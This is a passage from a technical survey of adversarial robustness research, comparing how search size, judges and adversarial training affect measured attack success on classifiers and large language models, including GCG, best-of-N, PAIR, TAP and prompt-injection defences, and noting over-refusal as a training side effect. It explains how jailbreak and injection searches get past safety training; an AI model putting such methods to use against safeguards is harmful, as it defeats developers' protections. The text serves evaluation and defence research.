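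Protection did not reliably extend to inserted sentences. HotFlip training barely changed how often they succeeded on any of the three models. Training on inserted content cut their success rate on the reranker from 21.1% to 0.2%, but raised that of HotFlip swaps from 97.9% to 100%. On the reward model, the same training also gave some protection against the editing attacks, for example lowering the success rate of character and word edits from 93.3% to 85.0%.

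Tamber and colleagues also combined training on HotFlip swaps, character and word edits, inserted content, and small changes to the model's numerical representation of the text. This cut the success rate of attacks on the reward model to 64.7% for HotFlip swaps, 62.7% for character and word edits, and 0.03% for inserted sentences. Language-model swaps, which the training did not include, still succeeded 97.0% of the time.

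### Small searches exaggerate robustness

Tamber and colleagues directly tested how search size affects the apparent benefit of training. They trained a retriever heavily against character and word edits, then attacked it with a small and a large beam search using the same kinds of edits.

| Search | Candidates tested, at most | Success, ordinary training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
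| Width 8, 128 steps | 8,192 | 72.2% | 9.3% |
| Width 16, 512 steps | 131,072 | 99.7% | 78.0% |

Training appears to have stopped nearly nine in ten of the successful attacks in the small search, but about two in ten in the large one. If we count an input as breakable when the large search broke it, the small search found at most 72% of the breakable inputs before training and at most 12% after.

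Those percentages reflect a difference in allowed texts as well as input coverage. Each step is an edit, so the large search could make up to 512 edits and the small one only 128. Some of the inputs that only the large search broke may have no adversarial example within 128 edits. Even so, a report based on the small search alone would have been very misleading about how well the retriever withstands a more persistent attacker.

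### When training on one attack protects against others

The strongest contrary evidence comes from detectors of machine-generated text. *Iron Sharpens Iron* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes GREATER, a system that trains a detector together with a greedy attack. The attack uses a separate model to rank tokens by importance and suggest replacements, then replaces tokens in that order until the detector classifies the text as human-written. It then restores any original tokens it can while still fooling the detector. Each training step updates both the attack and the detector, so the adversarial examples adapt as the detector changes.

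The table compares this with ordinary training and with two simpler defences that train on edited or paraphrased texts. It gives the success rates of several attacks, ending with GREATER's own.

| Test attack | Ordinary | Edited texts | Paraphrases | GREATER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed edits | 34.7% | 4.6% | 32.3% | 8.9% |
| Paraphrasing | 70.6% | 54.7% | 6.3% | 3.5% |
| TextFooler | 72.3% | 70.8% | 70.0% | 6.1% |
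| BERT-ATTACK | 71.5% | 69.3% | 63.5% | 5.7% |
| PWWS | 61.5% | 48.5% | 49.1% | 5.9% |
| GREATER's attack | 96.6% | 87.1% | 84.3% | 46.1% |

The two simpler defences worked well against the kind of change they had trained on but hardly affected TextFooler. GREATER cut the success rates of TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK and PWWS to about 6%, although it had trained on none of them. Training with a more thorough attack also seems to help. As Li and colleagues allowed the training attack more queries, the success rate of paraphrasing fell from 10.8% to 3.5%.

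GREATER's own attack still succeeded 46.1% of the time, so its rules allow adversarial versions of many texts. The 6% figures could mean that few adversarial texts remain under the other attacks' rules, or that those attacks now miss most of them. TextFooler, BERT-ATTACK and PWWS are all greedy searches that follow the detector's scores, so they could all miss the same adversarial texts. Only a full check or a quite different search under their rules could show which explanation is right.

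How a model uses the training examples also affects transfer. Formento, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *SemRoDe*, used TextFooler to make adversarial versions of a tenth of a film-review dataset, and then trained BERT on them in two ways. One added the edited texts to the training data. The other added a penalty to the loss,

loss = classification loss + λ × distance,

where the distance measures how far apart the original and edited texts are, as groups, in the model's internal representation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty pushes the model to represent both groups alike. The table gives robust accuracy against four attacks.

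| Training | TextFooler | PWWS | BERT-ATTACK | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 13.8% | 21.2% | 32.6% | 5.8% |
| TextFooler's examples added | 11.8% | 21.0% | 31.6% | 4.0% |
| TextFooler's examples with the penalty | 39.0% | 37.8% | 44.6% | 28.6% |

Only adding the examples did not help, even against TextFooler. With the penalty, TextFooler examples raised robust accuracy by 12 to 25 points against all four attacks, which take their substitutes from different sources. The examples were made offline and were very few compared with the number of allowed texts, so low set coverage and outdated examples don't always prevent a defence from transferring. But Formento and colleagues used a greedy search for all four test attacks, so the experiment shows transfer between sources of substitutes, but not whether a different search would find more.

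Training on several attacks can also protect against one left out of training. In *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor*, Bespalov, Bhabesh and colleagues (2024) attacked a BERT model that sorts tweets into hateful, offensive and benign. Their attack, ToxicTrap, substitutes synonyms and changes characters in a toxic tweet until the model classifies it as benign. With words ranked by the unknown-token method, it succeeded on 72.2% of the tweets it attacked. Training the model on ToxicTrap cut this rate to 11.2%, while training it on five other attacks instead cut the rate to 6.1%.

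The five attacks shared components with ToxicTrap, and the model trained on them also saw more adversarial examples, so variety may not be the only reason it did better. It also got worse at classifying unedited tweets. Its average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.73 to 0.685, while training on ToxicTrap alone gave a score of 0.738. Since ToxicTrap only tries to make toxic tweets look benign, a model can resist it partly by becoming more likely to call any tweet toxic. A lower attack success rate alone therefore doesn't show that the model understands edited text better.

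## Evidence from large language models

A classifier chooses from a fixed list of answers, so it is easy to check whether an edited text fooled it. A large language model writes free text, and most attacks are meant to make it write or do something its developer trained it not to. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user and wants an answer to a request that the model should refuse. In a prompt injection, the attacker's text reaches the model through material it reads. Greedy and stochastic searches can find both kinds of attack, but their coverage is much harder to define than it is for attacks on classifiers.

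### What counts as an adversarial example

Jailbreaks, like other free-form prompts, have no fixed list of permitted edits. Even a strict length limit leaves far too many texts to check. A vocabulary of 30,000 tokens allows about 10⁸⁹ strings of 20 tokens.

A second model usually decides whether the attack worked. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 510 harmful behaviours, counts an attack as successful if the model carries out the behaviour or clearly tries to. For most behaviours, a language model fine-tuned for the purpose makes that judgment. The benchmark fixes the length of the answer at 512 tokens. With older judging methods, which looked for set phrases, the length alone could change the success rate by up to 30%.

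Language models also usually choose their words partly at random, so a prompt can fail once and succeed the next time. Let p(z) be the probability that the judge accepts the model's answer to the prompt z. A prompt that works once in a thousand attempts is far more useful to an attacker who can make thousands of attempts than to one who can make only one, so there is no natural cutoff on p(z) for including a prompt in A(x). Mazeika and colleagues avoid this problem by making the model always pick its most probable next token, which gives every prompt a single answer.

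Input coverage can still be defined for large language models by counting harmful behaviours instead of inputs. But its denominator is unknown, because nobody knows how many of these behaviours can be elicited by at least one permitted prompt. Set coverage has no usable denominator.

### Greedy token search and repeated sampling

The best-known greedy attack on language models is Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which works much like HotFlip. It adds a string of tokens to the request and changes one token per step. To choose the change, it uses the gradient to shortlist substitutes for every position, runs the model on a random sample of them, and keeps the one that most raises the probability of a chosen target output. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) uses a version that shortlists 5,120 single-token changes at each step and tests 128 of them, or 2.5%.

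Repeated random sampling, or best-of-N, sends the same request or random variations of it N times and succeeds if the judge accepts any of the answers. Each attempt requires one answer from the model and one judgment. A step of GCG requires both, plus computation equivalent to about 131 runs of the model on the prompt.

### How repeated attempts change the success rate

If attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in N follows the hit-probability formula for random draws. The difficulty is that p varies greatly between behaviours. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that it follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For large N, the attack success rate is then approximately

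1 − [Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)] × N^(−α),

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. With α = 0.4 and β = 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in a simulation, a single attempt succeeds on 9% of behaviours, 100 attempts on about 73% and 1,000 on about 89%. Each tenfold increase in attempts leaves about 40% of the unbroken behaviours unbroken.

Which of two attacks succeeds more often can depend on the number of attempts, N. Against GPT-4.1-mini, random variation of the prompt succeeded less often than a trained attack model on the first attempt but more often by the fifteenth. Feng and colleagues also predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts from 100 attempts per behaviour, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

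Their formula approaches 100% as N grows because it uses a beta distribution, which gives no behaviour a success probability of exactly zero. Under this assumption every behaviour is breakable, so the success rate and the input coverage are equal at N attempts. If the model never produces some behaviours, the formula will eventually predict too many successes. Tests with 1,000 attempts can't show whether such behaviours exist, because they can't distinguish a probability of zero from one in a million.

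The N attempts also have to differ. A fixed prompt sent to a model with no randomness gives the same answer every time, so 1,000 attempts find no more than one would. To check for this, *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends dividing the typical number of distinct answers per behaviour by N. This ratio was 0.97 to 1.00 in its main experiments. The check detects exact repeats, but it counts two refusals in different words as distinct.

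To measure how reliably an attack works, some researchers count a success only if every attempt succeeds. *The Great Pretender* (2026) explains that the success rate measured this way falls as the number of attempts increases. A prompt that works half the time has a 99.9% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts, but only a 0.1% chance of succeeding all ten times.

### When two success rates can be compared

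*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing success rates. The rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and the measurements must estimate those quantities accurately.

Their main example violates the first condition. An earlier paper reported that varying the model's sampling settings succeeded on 89% of requests to Llama 2 13B, against 31% for GCG. But that method had 392 answers to choose from for each request, while GCG had one. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, the probability that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%, so the comparison does not show which method is better.

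Chouldechova and colleagues then tested resampling as a baseline. They sent each of 160 unaltered requests to Llama 2 7B 50 times, with a high randomness setting, and succeeded at least once on 83% of them. An earlier study of 17 jailbreak methods had reported a success rate of 88% for the best method on this model, and under 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little. But many of the jailbreak methods may have found no more than an attacker could find by repeating the same request.

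The second condition also fails for some of those 160 requests. Of the ten about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues found that complying with one would clearly break the developer's policy, complying with two clearly would not, and the other seven were borderline. Counting an answer to a harmless question as a successful attack is the same mistake as counting a synonym substitution that changes a review's true label.

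Judges make errors too. Suppose a judge accepts a share t of truly harmful answers and wrongly accepts a share f of the others. With one answer per request, the expected success rate is

t × true rate + f × (1 − true rate).

If two models each give a harmful answer half the time, a judge that labels 80% of each model's answers correctly can still make them appear to differ in safety, because it can make different errors on each. If the judge labels 90% of the first model's harmful answers and 30% of its harmless answers as harmful, that model's measured rate of harmful answers is 60%. If those figures are 76% and 16% for the second model, its measured rate is 46%.

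Repeated sampling makes the effect of false acceptances much worse. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of refusals and its errors are independent, a model that refuses all 392 times still has a 98% chance of counting as broken.

### A model trained against GCG

Mazeika and colleagues trained a model called R2D2 against GCG, using a pool of 180 adversarial prompts. In each round, they updated eight of the prompts with five steps of GCG against the current model, then trained the model to refuse them. Every 50 rounds, they reset a fifth of the pool to keep the prompts varied. This is a form of online augmentation. Reusing the pool avoids starting each search from scratch, which would take about 20 minutes per prompt.

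The next table compares R2D2 with Zephyr, a model built from the same base without this training. AutoDAN uses a genetic algorithm that starts from handwritten prompts. In the last three attacks, another language model writes the prompts, taking earlier attempts into account.

| Attack | Zephyr | R2D2 |
|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% |
| GCG strings made on other models | 61.1% | 0.0% |
| AutoDAN | 75.0% | 17.0% |
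| Stochastic few-shot | 62.0% | 43.5% |
| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% |
| TAP | 66.5% | 60.8% |

The contrast is greater on HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours, which need no accompanying document. Against R2D2, GCG succeeded on none and TAP on 76.5%. Testing with GCG alone would have made R2D2 look completely robust on these behaviours.

The attacks' different rules probably explain much of this gap. GCG can only add a string of tokens, whereas TAP can rewrite the whole request, so TAP's successes don't prove that GCG missed anything it was allowed to find. Misleading gradients are a less likely explanation, because strings made on other models also failed, and those don't depend on R2D2's gradients. This evidence is limited, since those strings had been optimised to fool other models.

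Training protected much better against AutoDAN than against stochastic few-shot, even though both rely on random choices, so the results don't divide neatly into greedy and stochastic searches.

Part of R2D2's improvement over Zephyr against GCG comes from refusing plain harmful requests rather than from resisting adversarial text. Zephyr had no training to refuse harmful requests and complied with 83% of the standard requests when simply asked, compared with 1% for R2D2. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that protecting a model against a wide range of attacks may require training it on several kinds.

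### Training on attacks that are too alike

A much-cited warning about narrow training comes from research on prompt injection. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the model Qwen3-4B on fixed injections together with new ones from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The attacker had settled on two ways of phrasing its instructions. Damianakis and Psounis report that adding its attacks to the training raised the success rate of an unseen family of attacks from 25.7% to 30.7%.

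The original experiment is weaker evidence than the summary suggests. It compares the model before and after all the adversarial training, so it does not isolate the effect of the two-template attacks. The same training reduced the average success of unseen fixed attacks from 33.3% to 19.6%, and that of a genetic search from 57.5% to 40.0%. Training on a narrow set of attacks therefore helped overall, though it apparently made one family of attacks more effective. That rise was five points on at most 420 test cases, so it may partly be chance. Training also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the model completed when there was no attack, from 61.9% to 49.5%.

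He and colleagues then rewarded the attacker for strategies that a dictionary of earlier attacks explained poorly. For each stage of the run, they trained a new defender on that stage's attacks and tested it on another unseen family of attacks. That family's success rate fell from 50% at the first stage to 20% at the last with the reward, but rose from 20% to 25% without it. These trends support training on varied attacks, but the two runs started 30 percentage points apart and finished only five apart.

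The finished defence, RETA, kept the success rate of six adaptive attacks below 10%. Variety can explain only part of this result, because RETA also teaches the model to check each action against the user's task. In a separate comparison, adding this kind of reasoning to adversarial training cut the success rate of unseen fixed attacks from 19.6% to 4.2%.

*CHASE* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison by changing only the attacks used in training. Training on prompts from PAIR reduced attack success by an average of 28.6%, compared with 43.2% for prompts from an attacker trained by reinforcement learning. The model trained on PAIR prompts did well against PAIR but poorly against attacks that work differently.

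### Training on a wider distribution

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, distinguish two ways adversarial training can fall short. It may fail to find the worst change to each prompt, or it may start from too few kinds of prompt. Most earlier methods try to fix the first problem, often by shifting the model's numerical representation of the prompt instead of searching for words.

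Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), also widens the range of prompts. It uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, to write many prompts that fit a given harmful answer. The inpainting attack uses prompts written this way. The table gives attack success rates against Llama 3 8B on 100 behaviours.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack |
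|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Numerical shifts | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| MixAT (numerical shifts and GCG) | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
| Diffusion-written prompts | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% |
| DAT (diffusion-written prompts and numerical shifts) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

The last column also includes repeating the request. It shows how much a single attack can miss, since GCG succeeded on only 4% of behaviours after training with numerical shifts, but at least 88% were still breakable.

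The low figure for DAT is not directly comparable with those for the earlier defences. Unlike them, DAT trained on prompts from the same kind of generator that the inpainting attack uses, though for a different set of behaviours. Without that attack, DAT does no better than MixAT. A fair test of whether a wider training distribution protects against unfamiliar attacks would need a strong attack that neither DAT nor MixAT had trained on. Variety from diffusion-written prompts isn't enough by itself, because best-of-N sampling still succeeded on 88% of behaviours when training used only those prompts.

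Increasing the number of distinct training prompts per behaviour from 1 to 16 cut inpainting's success from 54% to 22%. The prompts had to be effective, since training on 16 ineffective ones per behaviour left success at 61%, higher than with one effective prompt. DAT also made the model refuse more harmless requests. On a test of harmless questions that sound dangerous, the share it answered fell from 66% to 46%, about the same as after training with numerical shifts alone.

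### Robustness against the attacker's compute

An attack can find more with a larger budget, so some researchers report how much computation an attack needs to succeed. Ehghaghi and colleagues plot the success rate against the total number of arithmetic operations, including those used by the judge and by any model that writes the attacks. The table shows how many trillions of operations per prompt each attack needs to succeed on half of HarmBench's 200 standard behaviours. The template attack picks at random from eight fixed ways to rephrase a request.

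| Model | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20.0 | 15.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 173.7 | 33.9 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 399.7 | 38.9 | 22.8 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | not reached | 31.3 | 21.2 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion, with extra safety training | 189.0 | 44.8 | 24.5 |

From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, the compute used by GCG grew twentyfold, while that used by the templates grew less than threefold. Much of GCG's increase arises because it runs the model 131 times at every step, and each run takes more compute on a larger model.

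Extra safety training of Qwen3 increased the effort PAIR needed by 43% but helped GCG, whose success rate within ten steps rose from 36% to 67%. An attacker can choose whichever method takes the least effort, and the effort needed for the templates rose by only 16%. GCG often runs for hundreds of steps, so a result of "not reached" within ten is weak evidence of how many behaviours it could eventually break.

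Defenders can also use more computation. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) studied classifiers based on language models and found that doubling the compute for both the attack and adversarial training made the attack more successful at every model size tested. The attack's advantage was smaller against larger models, and the study suggests that scale could eventually favour the defender. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) found that letting OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer made many attacks less successful, without any adversarial training. Reports of attack success rates for such models therefore need to state both the model's reasoning budget and the attacker's compute budget.

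### Counting the kinds of attack

Researchers can still measure category coverage, the share of known kinds of attack that succeed. Damianakis and Psounis compared two strategies against Qwen3.6-35B with 529 attempts per scenario. Refining a strong initial injection broke 67.0% of the scenarios and used 20 of the 34 techniques in their taxonomy. Trying every sub-technique in turn broke 42.9% but used 31 techniques. Refinement therefore revealed fewer of the ways the model fails, and would supply less varied training data.

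A search can also miss many of the successful attacks that a single technique can produce. Damianakis and Psounis cite Google DeepMind tests on Gemini 3.8 Flash in which a general adaptive attack broke 40% of scenarios, while an attack restricted to one technique broke 64%. If the general attack could also use that technique, its input coverage was at most 63%.

When a technique has no successes, the model may resist it or the search may have used it badly. Three techniques that never worked in the sweep by Damianakis and Psounis did work for another attacker. The count of successful techniques also depends on the taxonomy and on a language model that assigns each success to a technique.

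Counts of distinct findings have similar limits. Wei and colleagues found 47 vulnerabilities in GPT-OSS-20B, while the best competing method found 23 and human experts found 12 with the same number of queries. If vulnerabilities were counted the same way for every method, the best competing method found at most 49% of those that exist. However, the count of 47 does not show how many Wei and colleagues missed.

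### What a failed search shows

Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that if none of 520 independent prompts produces a harmful answer, the harm rate for prompts of that kind is below 0.57% with 95% confidence. A model that gives a harmful answer to one prompt in a thousand would give none in 59% of such tests.

Benchmark prompts are rarely independent, because many come from the same few templates. If each template supplies 25 prompts and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones. The bound also applies only to prompts like those in the test, and an attacker can choose others.

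An adaptive attack needs a different calculation, because each prompt depends on the answers to earlier ones. Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial, even if it includes 100 prompts. Let q₁ be the probability that the campaign succeeds against a model with an elevated risk, and q₀ the probability that it succeeds against one with an acceptable risk. A failed campaign multiplies the odds that the model has an elevated risk by

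(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀).

With q₁ at 90% and q₀ at 10%, failure divides the odds by nine. With q₀ at 85% instead, failure reduces the odds by only a third, because the attack succeeds against most models of either kind. An attack's success rate therefore doesn't determine how much evidence its failure provides.

The same formula applies when an attack fails to break a particular behaviour. If the judge never wrongly accepts an answer, q₀ is zero and q₁ is the attack's input coverage. Starting from a 50% chance that the behaviour is breakable, a failed attack with 75% coverage lowers the chance to 20%, but one with 20% coverage lowers it only to 44%.

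Kaur recommends measuring q₁ on a positive control, a model known to have the fault. Adversarial training can make this control misleading. In the film-review experiment, it cut HotFlip's input coverage from 75% to 20%, so a tester who had measured coverage on the ordinary model would have treated each failed search on the trained model as much stronger evidence of robustness than it was.
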